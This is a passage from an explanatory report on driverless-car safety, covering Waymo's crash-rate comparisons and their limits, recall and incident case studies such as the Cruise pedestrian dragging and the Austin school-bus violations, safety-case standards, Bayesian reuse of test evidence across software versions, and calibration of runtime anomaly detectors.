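Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now, but a simulation of past crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

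### Empty cars, average drivers and disclosure

Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study, along with the absence of freeway driving. Jang measured the effect in 167 of the more severe driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Someone was injured in 43.8% of the crashes in which the driverless car was occupied and 13.8% of those in which it was empty. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars to empty cars.

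Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell by 82% too, empty cars can't explain most of the improvement. A rough adjustment supports this. If injuries had been as common in Jang's empty cars as in the occupied ones, total injury crashes would have been 56% higher. The same increase would raise Waymo's 183 to about 285, still 72% below the benchmark.

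A second criticism is that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the benchmark measures the change from current driving, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A related objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than average. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. There is still no comparison with careful drivers.

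The crash records also cover a limited range of driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars use only mapped urban roads. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that automated vehicles are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies are currently allowed to operate. Waymo's benchmark accounts for location but not time of day, and none of its five cities has much snow.

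Sceptics also worry that companies have a reason to underreport crashes. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, that its cars' sensors detect even minor contact, and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies. Waymo also publishes the federal report number of each crash, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. This makes the counts much easier to check than an unsupported company figure, but companies still write the crash descriptions.

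Jang found that the written description left out the injury in 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, and the airbag deployment in 20 of 112 crashes with a deployed airbag. The companies had recorded these facts elsewhere on the form, so the omissions aren't evidence of concealment. But when Jang gave a language model only the descriptions, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in just 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

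### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may delay treatment for somebody who then dies, but the crash rate doesn't change if there is no collision. The rate also doesn't change when a car passes a stopped school bus and the children happen to stay on the pavement. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes between other vehicles if its own car made no contact, even if its car may have contributed. Human crash records also omit vehicles that made no contact, so the comparison is fair, but neither total includes this kind of harm.

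Crash records can miss dangerous driving around roadworks. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* notes that federal records contained no incidents involving freeway construction in Phoenix. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's reason was that the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Regulators can act on such near misses long before there are enough injuries to measure. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not include freeway crashes.

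### Why other companies' rates are unknown

Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS says other companies do not. The IIHS study found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, some with a human supervisor on board. Zoox's crash rate would be about the human rate if its vehicles had driven 2.5 million miles, and about Waymo's if they had driven 8 million. The crash reports don't show which figure is closer to Zoox's actual mileage.

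In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asks for monthly mileage from every company, broken down by location. It also asks for one up-to-date record per crash and an end to redacting entire descriptions. Until companies disclose their mileage, Waymo's results can't support a claim about the whole industry. Jang's method can include every company, but it shows only which kinds of crash are relatively common, not how often a company's cars crash.

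### Why crash rates cannot credit a training method

Waymo's crash rate reflects its whole system, which includes the driving models, the sensors, the maps, the layer that checks proposed paths, the choice of roads, and the remote staff who help cars in unusual situations. A low crash rate therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning on rare scenes contributed, or how much.

Changes over time don't isolate the effect of training either. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But since June 2025, companies no longer have to report many collisions in which another vehicle hits theirs, no one is injured and the damage is under $1,000. Some of the decline therefore comes from the new rules, and Waymo also changed its software, vehicles and service areas during those years.

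The published rates also combine many software versions, because dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less precise. If the whole fleet switched to a newly adapted model and drove 16 million miles in four weeks, it would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate. A model that was 50% worse would have about 16, but one that was no worse than average would also have 16 or more about 8% of the time. Serious crashes are even less informative, because a model that made them ten times as frequent would still have a 17% chance of having none in those four weeks.

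Waymo could measure the effect of a training method by running the old and new models at the same time on the same streets. But each model would have to drive about 415 million miles, about 1.5 times the distance in the fleet's entire record, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in injury crashes at 95% confidence.

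## Incidents and recalls in unusual situations

Investigation reports and recall filings explain why individual cars failed in unusual situations, often second by second. Crash rates can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers overall, but they don't explain individual failures. A company that finds a safety defect in its driving software has to file a recall with NHTSA, even if it fixes the defect with a remote update. The filing gives the company's own account of the defect and the remedy.

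### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

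Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the robotaxi did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The woman was crossing its lane | Predicted that she would get across and kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path met the Nissan's | Did not consider a collision between the two |
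| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Captured the collision on camera and continued at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | She was still against the Nissan | Lost track of her, then detected her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She entered its lane 21.5 feet ahead | Sped up slightly from 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | She was directly ahead | Sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | Its front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Classified the collision as a side impact |
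| 1.78 | She was under the car | Came to a stop |
| 1.83 | She was still under the car | Began to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It had dragged her about 20 feet | Stopped for good |

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi initially detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. But its software did not use their predicted paths to anticipate that they might collide, or that the collision might send her into the robotaxi's lane.

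Even then, it could have avoided hitting her. When she entered its lane, stopping within 21.5 feet (6.6 m) required a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. By the time the software sent the braking command half a second later, the gap was down to about 2.1 m and the car needed 17 m/s², more than its tyres could deliver. (These figures ignore the woman's own movement and the delay before the brakes act. Exponent allowed for the delay and also found that immediate braking would have avoided contact.)

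The dragging resulted from a general rule about what to do after a collision. Cruise explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* that its software often pulled the car out of traffic and at other times kept it stationary. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Engineers call the stable stop at the end of this manoeuvre a minimal risk condition.

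The rule was wrong here because moving the car was far more dangerous than leaving it in the road. The software pulled the car over because it had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the woman. It also had the car's position wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little reason to pull over.

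A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise employees called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Developers could hardly have collected many examples of it. But they could have given the car a safer rule without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash, such as staying still after hitting anything that might be a person until someone has checked. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

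Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles after a pedestrian crash. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur as often as once every 10 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, such collisions could be frequent in a large fleet, since Waymo's now drives 10 million miles in about two and a half weeks. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits when the company filed the recall, so the crash offers little evidence about whether the fix worked on the road.

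Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, later had a similar problem. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into one of its stationary robotaxis and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox acknowledged that its vehicles could lose track of a person lying right next to them and drive off. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles within two weeks.

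### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, even though the bus still had its stop arm out.

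The rule had existed before the September release without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous when a change to one part of the software altered the information the rule received. Waymo didn't say whether the change involved fine-tuning, but fine-tuning a prediction model carries the same risk. The fine-tuned model could predict traffic better on average and still trigger the wrong response in another part of the system, which a test of the prediction model alone would not reveal.

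Waymo traced the first known event to September 22 and identified the cause in October. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall on December 10. By then it knew of 12 related citations, all from before the update was complete, and no collisions.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) records that on November 24, NHTSA asked Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district citing 19 documented violations. Five of the 19 came after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Some of those five may have happened during the rollout, before every car had the new version.

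However, the rollout can't explain the later cases. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more violations in December and one on January 12, 2026, which brought the district's count to 24. Audacy reports another on March 25.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found a different immediate cause for the January 12 violation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the priority of two rules in the car's software would not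 have prevented the assistant's mistake.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the defect, into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. Opening a query doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

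The later violations show that the update did not solve the whole problem, but it may still have reduced the rate. NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period after the update than before it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, 60% would have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. Waymo's period without citations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes the summer holidays.

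Austin's school police compared Waymo with human drivers who had received a citation, about 98% of whom did not receive a second. This comparison treats all of Waymo's cars as one driver, who meets far more school buses than any human does. It still shows an important difference, because a software fault, unlike a human driver's mistake, can repeat in every car until the company corrects it.

### Floods and roadworks

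On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a permanent remedy, it restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

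The interim remedy did not prevent another incident. On May 20, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning. Restrictions that depend on such warnings can't keep cars off roads that flood before a warning is issued. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service for a week and also suspended service in cities including Austin, Dallas and Houston because of storms.

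Waymo's cars also drove into closed roads and construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company listed six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said these cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given higher priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

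Waymo then restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. All of them had the new software by June 29. It recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. California still had concerns after the recall and imposed its freeway ban in November.

### Smoke and emergency scenes

A real incident closely resembles the burning-vehicle example used throughout this report. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and that emergency crews had not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles and released an update on July 15. According to Zoox in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), this was the only such event it had experienced.

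In a July 8 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described an industry-wide pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, a term for a system being inadequate for a situation even when nothing has malfunctioned. Exponent had likewise found no hardware or software fault behind the Cruise crash.

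NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A city has emergencies every day, so a large fleet will regularly encounter them, even though any one car may seldom do so. San Francisco's fire chief had already documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses in 2023, according to FreightWaves.

### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across part of the city. Hundreds of Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions, according to Legal Reader, and some blocked emergency vehicles. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars. These figures come from secondary reports, so they are less certain than those in the recall filings.

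A dark traffic light is manageable for one car, which can wait for help from a remote assistant, but a blackout can create the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. If 300 cars each need one minute of help and 30 assistants are available, the last cars wait about ten minutes, and the queues behind them may create new problems. A simulation with only one tested car would not show these delays or their effects.

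A system malfunction, rather than a blackout, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road in Wuhan, China, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

### Which failures more training examples could fix

These incidents have four main causes, although several incidents involve more than one:

| Cause | Examples | Could more training examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not recognise an object | Smoke at the fire scene, ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, the woman's legs in the Cruise camera images | Yes, if the sensors capture the object |
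| The software misreads the situation | A frontal impact classified as a side impact | Partly, but relevant recordings are scarce |
| The software recognises the hazard but follows the wrong rule | Driving slowly into detected floodwater, moving off to avoid blocking a school bus | Only if training also changes the rule |
| Many vehicles fail at once | The San Francisco blackout, the Wuhan malfunction | Very little |

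Smoke is a good candidate for the methods described earlier because developers can collect or generate images of it, and general vision-language models have probably been trained on many such images. Developers would also need examples of harmless steam from manholes, or the car might learn to stop for that too.

Post-collision behaviour is harder to learn from recordings because so few recordings include a collision. Simulation could supply useful examples, but only if the training reward still depends on how the vehicle responds after the collision.

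In the San Antonio flood, the car detected the water, so training on more pictures of floods labelled "water" would improve only detection, which had worked. Examples that pair deep water with stopping could help an end-to-end model. In a system with explicit rules, engineers may have to change the rule itself. Waymo did this after the school-bus violations, when it stopped its software from prioritizing the rule against blocking other vehicles over the duty to stay stopped.

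Training cars to handle dark traffic lights would reduce their need for help in a blackout, but it wouldn't protect the fleet from every shared failure. The company also needs enough remote staff and a way to move stranded cars quickly. Shared failures make failure rates harder to estimate, because the rule of three and similar calculations assume independent trials. The seven Bay Area construction-zone events all happened on one day, so they provide less information about the failure rate than seven unrelated events would.

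### How often such failures happen

Case reports can't show how often a failure occurs, because they rarely include the number of times a car met the same situation. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If the cars had 2,000 encounters a week the previous autumn, the 12 citations over seven weeks would amount to about one per 1,200 encounters. But if only a tenth of those encounters involved a bus with its stop arm out, the rate would be one per 120 such encounters. Neither rate includes uncited violations.

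The number of reported failures also depends on how closely vehicles are monitored. Every school bus in Austin has cameras that record passing cars, so the district can detect violations that might go unnoticed elsewhere. No comparable system records robotaxis driving through smoke. Companies may also leave important facts out of their reports. Cruise later admitted filing a false report that omitted the dragging in the San Francisco crash, and FreightWaves reports that the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

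Successes are recorded even less often than failures. Normally no one files a report when a car stops at a flooded road or stays behind a school bus, so a list of failures isn't enough to tell whether the system handles 90% or 99.99% of such situations correctly.

Even a detailed report may not show whether a human would have done better. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that Waymo's model estimated an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the same initial speed, but a careful driver might have approached the school more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars should behave near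 schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

To show that a fix works, a company would have to count successful encounters as well as failures. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 encounters without a violation to establish that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. A fleet that encounters 2,000 stopped school buses a week could collect that evidence in 15 weeks if its software stayed the same.

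## The safety case for an adapted model

A company that is still fixing its driving software is unlikely to leave it unchanged for 15 weeks. Developers have to decide whether each retrained model is safe enough to carry people before it has driven far on public roads. They justify this decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

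### What the standards cover

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. A developer might start with the claim that its robotaxis are acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix. It would divide this into narrower claims, for example that the cars obey police officers, and support each with an argument and evidence. The standard requires the developer to consider a long list of possible hazards, have an independent assessor examine the argument, and, after release, track measurements that would show if a claim is false. It does not set a maximum crash rate.

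Retraining weakens every claim that relied on tests of the old model. To find those claims, a developer needs records that link each scenario to a test, a software version and a claim. Song, Hu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* and concluded that such traceable evidence is still insufficient.

The ISO standards deal with different causes of harm, as Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronics and software. It rates each hazard by its severity, by how often the situation occurs and by how easily somebody could control it. If the other two ratings are equal, a rarer situation calls for less rigorous development, although a large fleet may meet it every week. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies,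 such as the failures at emergency scenes that NHTSA described. It divides scenarios into four groups:

- Known and not hazardous: an ordinary red light that the model reliably obeys in tests.
- Known and hazardous: an officer overruling a red light, if tests show that the model ignores officers.
- Unknown and hazardous: a situation that nobody has thought to test and that the model would handle dangerously.
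- Unknown and not hazardous: an untested situation that the model would handle safely.

Developers reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it drives, and they find unknown hazards by searching for failures. Fine-tuning can make some hazardous scenarios safe while introducing hazards in others that were safe before. For example, the adapted model may respond safely to an officer directing traffic but no longer to an ordinary red light. The developer's records will still list the red light as safe until somebody repeats the old test.

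ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It treats a dataset as a product with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. For a fine-tuning dataset of police officers, the developer would specify which uniforms, gestures and weather to include, check the labels, keep test scenes separate and document the gaps. The guidance also covers the period after release, when a model may change. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated vehicle, so the developer also has to show that the rest of the system still works with the retrained model's outputs. It did not after the update that led to Waymo's school-bus violations. Neither document specifies how much retesting a changed model needs.

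### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to obey officers who wave cars through red lights. A car meets such an officer once per million miles, and fine-tuning cuts the failure rate in these encounters from 25% to 5%, which prevents 0.2 failures per million miles. The same car meets 400,000 ordinary red lights per million miles. If the new model wrongly runs one in two million of them, the gain is gone. (These numbers are invented, and the comparison treats both failures as equally harmful.)

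The target tests use officers, gestures and junctions absent from the training data. If the model fails in 15 of 300 independent encounters, the 95% interval for its failure rate is roughly 3–8%, well below the old 25%. The tests also need to include people whom the car must not obey, such as a pedestrian hailing a taxi or a builder waving to a colleague. This step relies mainly on controlled closed-loop tests, in simulation and with actors on a track, because too few encounters occur in road driving.

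Regression tests check whether the update has damaged anything the old version did well. By the rule of three, showing that the model wrongly runs fewer than one in two million red lights requires six million red lights without an error, or about 15 million miles of city driving. A large operator has ordinary recordings on that scale and can replay them through both versions, with people reviewing only the cases where one version would stop and the other would go. Open-loop replay is good enough for a car waiting at a light, because the car has not yet moved away from its recorded position.

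Small errors compound when a car merges or follows traffic, so the original and adapted models must also drive in closed-loop simulation. Accelerated tests can compare their crash rates in the same simulated traffic. An unrealistic simulator distorts both rates, so the comparison is usually more trustworthy than either rate alone, unless the developer trained the adapted model in that simulator. Waymo uses a separate AI critic to detect unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. People can then study the hardest cases, but they may never see a fault that the critic misses.

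In a staged release, the new version first runs in cars without controlling them, then with a person ready to take over, and then in a small part of the driverless fleet. If the fleet drives four million miles a week and 5% of it gets the update, those cars pass 80,000 red lights a week. A new fault that occurs at one light in 10,000 would appear about eight times in the first week, but the cars would meet an officer overruling the signal only once in five weeks. This last stage therefore gives good evidence about common driving but almost none about the situation that prompted the update.

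Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a way to pace the stages in which a clean record at one stage determines how much driving the developer allows next. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the probability that a car with $n$ failure-free miles will drive another $m$ without a failure is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After a million clean miles, the chance of a second clean million is only 50%, so a developer who wants to expand faster needs evidence from before the release.

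Once the whole fleet has the update, it meets about four officers each week who are overruling traffic lights, so 300 encounters take 75 weeks. The target tests therefore remain the main support for the claim about officers, while monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test. The logs need to distinguish types of failure. Four recorded red-light errors, for example, could be four needless stops or four cars driving into cross traffic. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when records omit the type of failure.

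The developer also needs a tested way to restore the old version and a rule, written before the release, for when to restore it. A fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles would appear about six times a day in the full fleet but only twice a week in the 5% stage. Timed drills are the best evidence that a rollback works. A rollback also brings back the old version's failures with officers, so the safety case for that version has to remain valid.

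### Whether the old version's miles count

Strictly, tests run on a model before it was adapted don't support a reliability claim about the adapted model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests count towards such a claim only if they use the same version of the software. It acknowledges that a statistical model might carry confidence over to a new version, but considers this probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain well enough how they reach their decisions. A small change to the weights can alter behaviour anywhere, including on tasks the model handled correctly before adaptation, which is known as forgetting.

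If evidence must be collected afresh for each software version, a fleet can gather enough to support claims about injuries but not about deaths. A fleet that drives four million miles a week and updates its software every six weeks collects 24 million miles per version. At Waymo's average rate, that would include about 16 injury crashes, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.0 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for Waymo's human benchmark. The fleet could therefore show that each version has a lower injury-crash rate than the benchmark, though only after release. Even with no deaths in 24 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 11 times the human rate. Reaching RAND's 275 million miles would take 69 weeks without an update, which would delay safety fixes.

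A Bayesian assessor starts with a belief about how the two versions are related and updates it with the evidence from both. Suppose a good version fails in one of every 10,000 scenarios and a bad one in just over one of every 1,000. Before any tests, the assessor assigns these probabilities:

| | New version good | New version bad |
|---|---|---|
| Old version good | 70% | 10% |
| Old version bad | 10% | 10% |

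The assessor is thus 80% confident that each version is good and 90% confident that the new one is no worse than the old. Now suppose that the old version completes 1,000 scenarios without a failure:

1. A good version would do this with a probability of 0.905 and a bad one with a probability of 0.368.
2. Multiplying the top row of the table by 0.905 and the bottom row by 0.368 leaves 63.3% and 9.0% in the top row, and 3.7% in each cell of the bottom row.
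3. The new version is good in 67.0 of the remaining 79.7 points, so confidence in it rises from 80% to 84%.

To reach 95% confidence, the new version would need 1,730 clean scenarios without the old evidence and 1,425 with it, so the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 305 new ones. Each additional old scenario helps less. Even an unlimited clean record for the old version would raise confidence in the new one only to 87.5% and replace about 620 new scenarios, because the update could still have turned a good version into a bad one.

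The result depends heavily on the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm. If that confidence were 84% instead of 90%, with the other two beliefs unchanged, the versions would count as unrelated in the table and the old scenarios would add no evidence.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) specify only the three beliefs instead of filling in the whole table. They then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs. In their example, which uses the same percentages and failure rates, 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. After 200 clean new scenarios, the old ones raise confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Both percentages look too high, because the table above is consistent with all three beliefs and gives 82.7% and 86.3%, and the lowest possible confidence can't be higher than those values.

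Their example also concerns a change of season with the software fixed, and they leave software updates to future work. An assessor can compare how often hazardous conditions occur in winter and summer, and in the example they fall from 14% of scenarios to 9%. After an update, the traffic is the same but the car behaves differently, so the assessor has to rely on regression tests to show that the new version is no worse. If those tests miss a fault, the miles driven with the old version will add false confidence.

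Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, identify further difficulties with the Bayesian approach. An assessor who begins with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long run of successes, which makes the testing futile. Tests may also resemble one another, as clips from a single drive do. Finally, a failure takes many successes to offset. In the example above, one failure of the new version cuts the odds that it is good to about a tenth of their previous value, and restoring them takes nearly 2,600 further failure-free scenarios.

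Developers can design an update in a way that makes the old version's miles more relevant. For example, they can put the new behaviour in a separate set of LoRA matrices that the car uses only when it detects a police officer. When the matrices are not in use, the new version computes exactly what the old one did, so the old record for that driving counts in full. The developer then has to test the new behaviour and how often the car uses the matrices by mistake. This answers much of the strict objection, but a developer who retrains the whole network cannot use this approach.

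### What level of risk is acceptable

This evidence has to be judged against a standard. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that some risk remains even when a system behaves exactly as specified, so developers need explicit acceptance criteria to define when a risk is unreasonable. One possible criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning the system causes less harm overall than human drivers do. A stricter one also requires that the system pose no unreasonable risk in any foreseeable situation.

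Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue for the stricter criterion using the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road. A system that fails every time it encounters a fallen motorcyclist can still have a high average time between failures, because such encounters are rare. They consider a high average necessary but not sufficient, because the failure is reproducible and will recur in every variation of the scene.

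Suppose a hypothetical system causes 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles and also kills every fallen motorcyclist it meets, one every 500 million miles. Its total of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles is less than half the human rate of 1.09, so it easily passes the first criterion, but it still fails the second.

Supporters of the average can reply that a stricter standard would cause more deaths. If a fleet driving 200 million miles a year stopped until its developers had fixed the fault, and human drivers took over those miles, deaths would rise by about 1.2 a year, while the fault causes 0.4 a year. This is a strong argument against grounding the fleet but a weaker one for leaving the fault alone, because the developer could make the cars slow down for any unidentified object in the lane while it works on a fix. The average also doesn't show who bears the risk, since a fallen motorcyclist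 gains little from passengers being safer.

One problem with the stricter criterion is deciding how narrowly to define a situation. Mobileye counts a failure as reproducible if its Meteor system can name the scenario. Almost any failure becomes certain under a specific enough description, such as "a motorcyclist in dark clothing lying beyond a crest at dusk", but the same failure may be hidden by a good pass rate if the情況 is described broadly as "an obstacle in the road". A usable rule would have to specify how broad each situation is and what failure rate is tolerable in it. By the rule of three, each situation with a 1% limit needs at least 300 tests without a failure.

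Companies and regulators already use both ideas. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes avoiding unreasonable risk as central to many leading safety methods, even though Waymo's public case relies heavily on average crash rates. Similarly, Waymo had to recall its software in the US over school buses and floods, even though its injury crash rate was far below the human benchmark.

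### Safeguards during driving

If developers can't test every situation in advance, a car can at least try to detect unfamiliar ones. A detector gives each scene a score, for example by measuring how much the model's internal features differ from those in the training data, and a score above some threshold triggers a response. This could work for thick smoke, but it is less suited to an officer at a red light, because only the combination is unfamiliar.

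Split-conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold. The developer runs the detector on $n$ normal examples that it did not train on, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerable share of false alarms. With 999 examples and $\alpha$ at 5%, this is the 950th score. A new normal example then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%, provided it comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

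Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings*, tested this on recordings of emergency manoeuvres. Their detector reads motion data in slices of a tenth of a second and warns if it predicts that the car will cross a calculated stability limit within the next 0.2 seconds. Crossing that limit stands in for an actual loss of control. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the detector raised alarms on 5.2% of normal slices and 98.2% of those just before an event. When speeds differed severely from those in the calibration data, the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 26.3%. The main monitor also needs 0.2 seconds of data before it can warn, and only 18.3% of the recordings with an event left enough time for that.

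Even if the guarantee holds, a false-alarm budget of 5% may be far too high, since at ten decisions a second it allows a false alarm every two seconds. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the budget $\alpha$ has to be 1/36,000, which requires at least 35,999 calibration examples. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed dangers, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Because fine-tuning can change the scores, the developer has to recalibrate the threshold for each new version.

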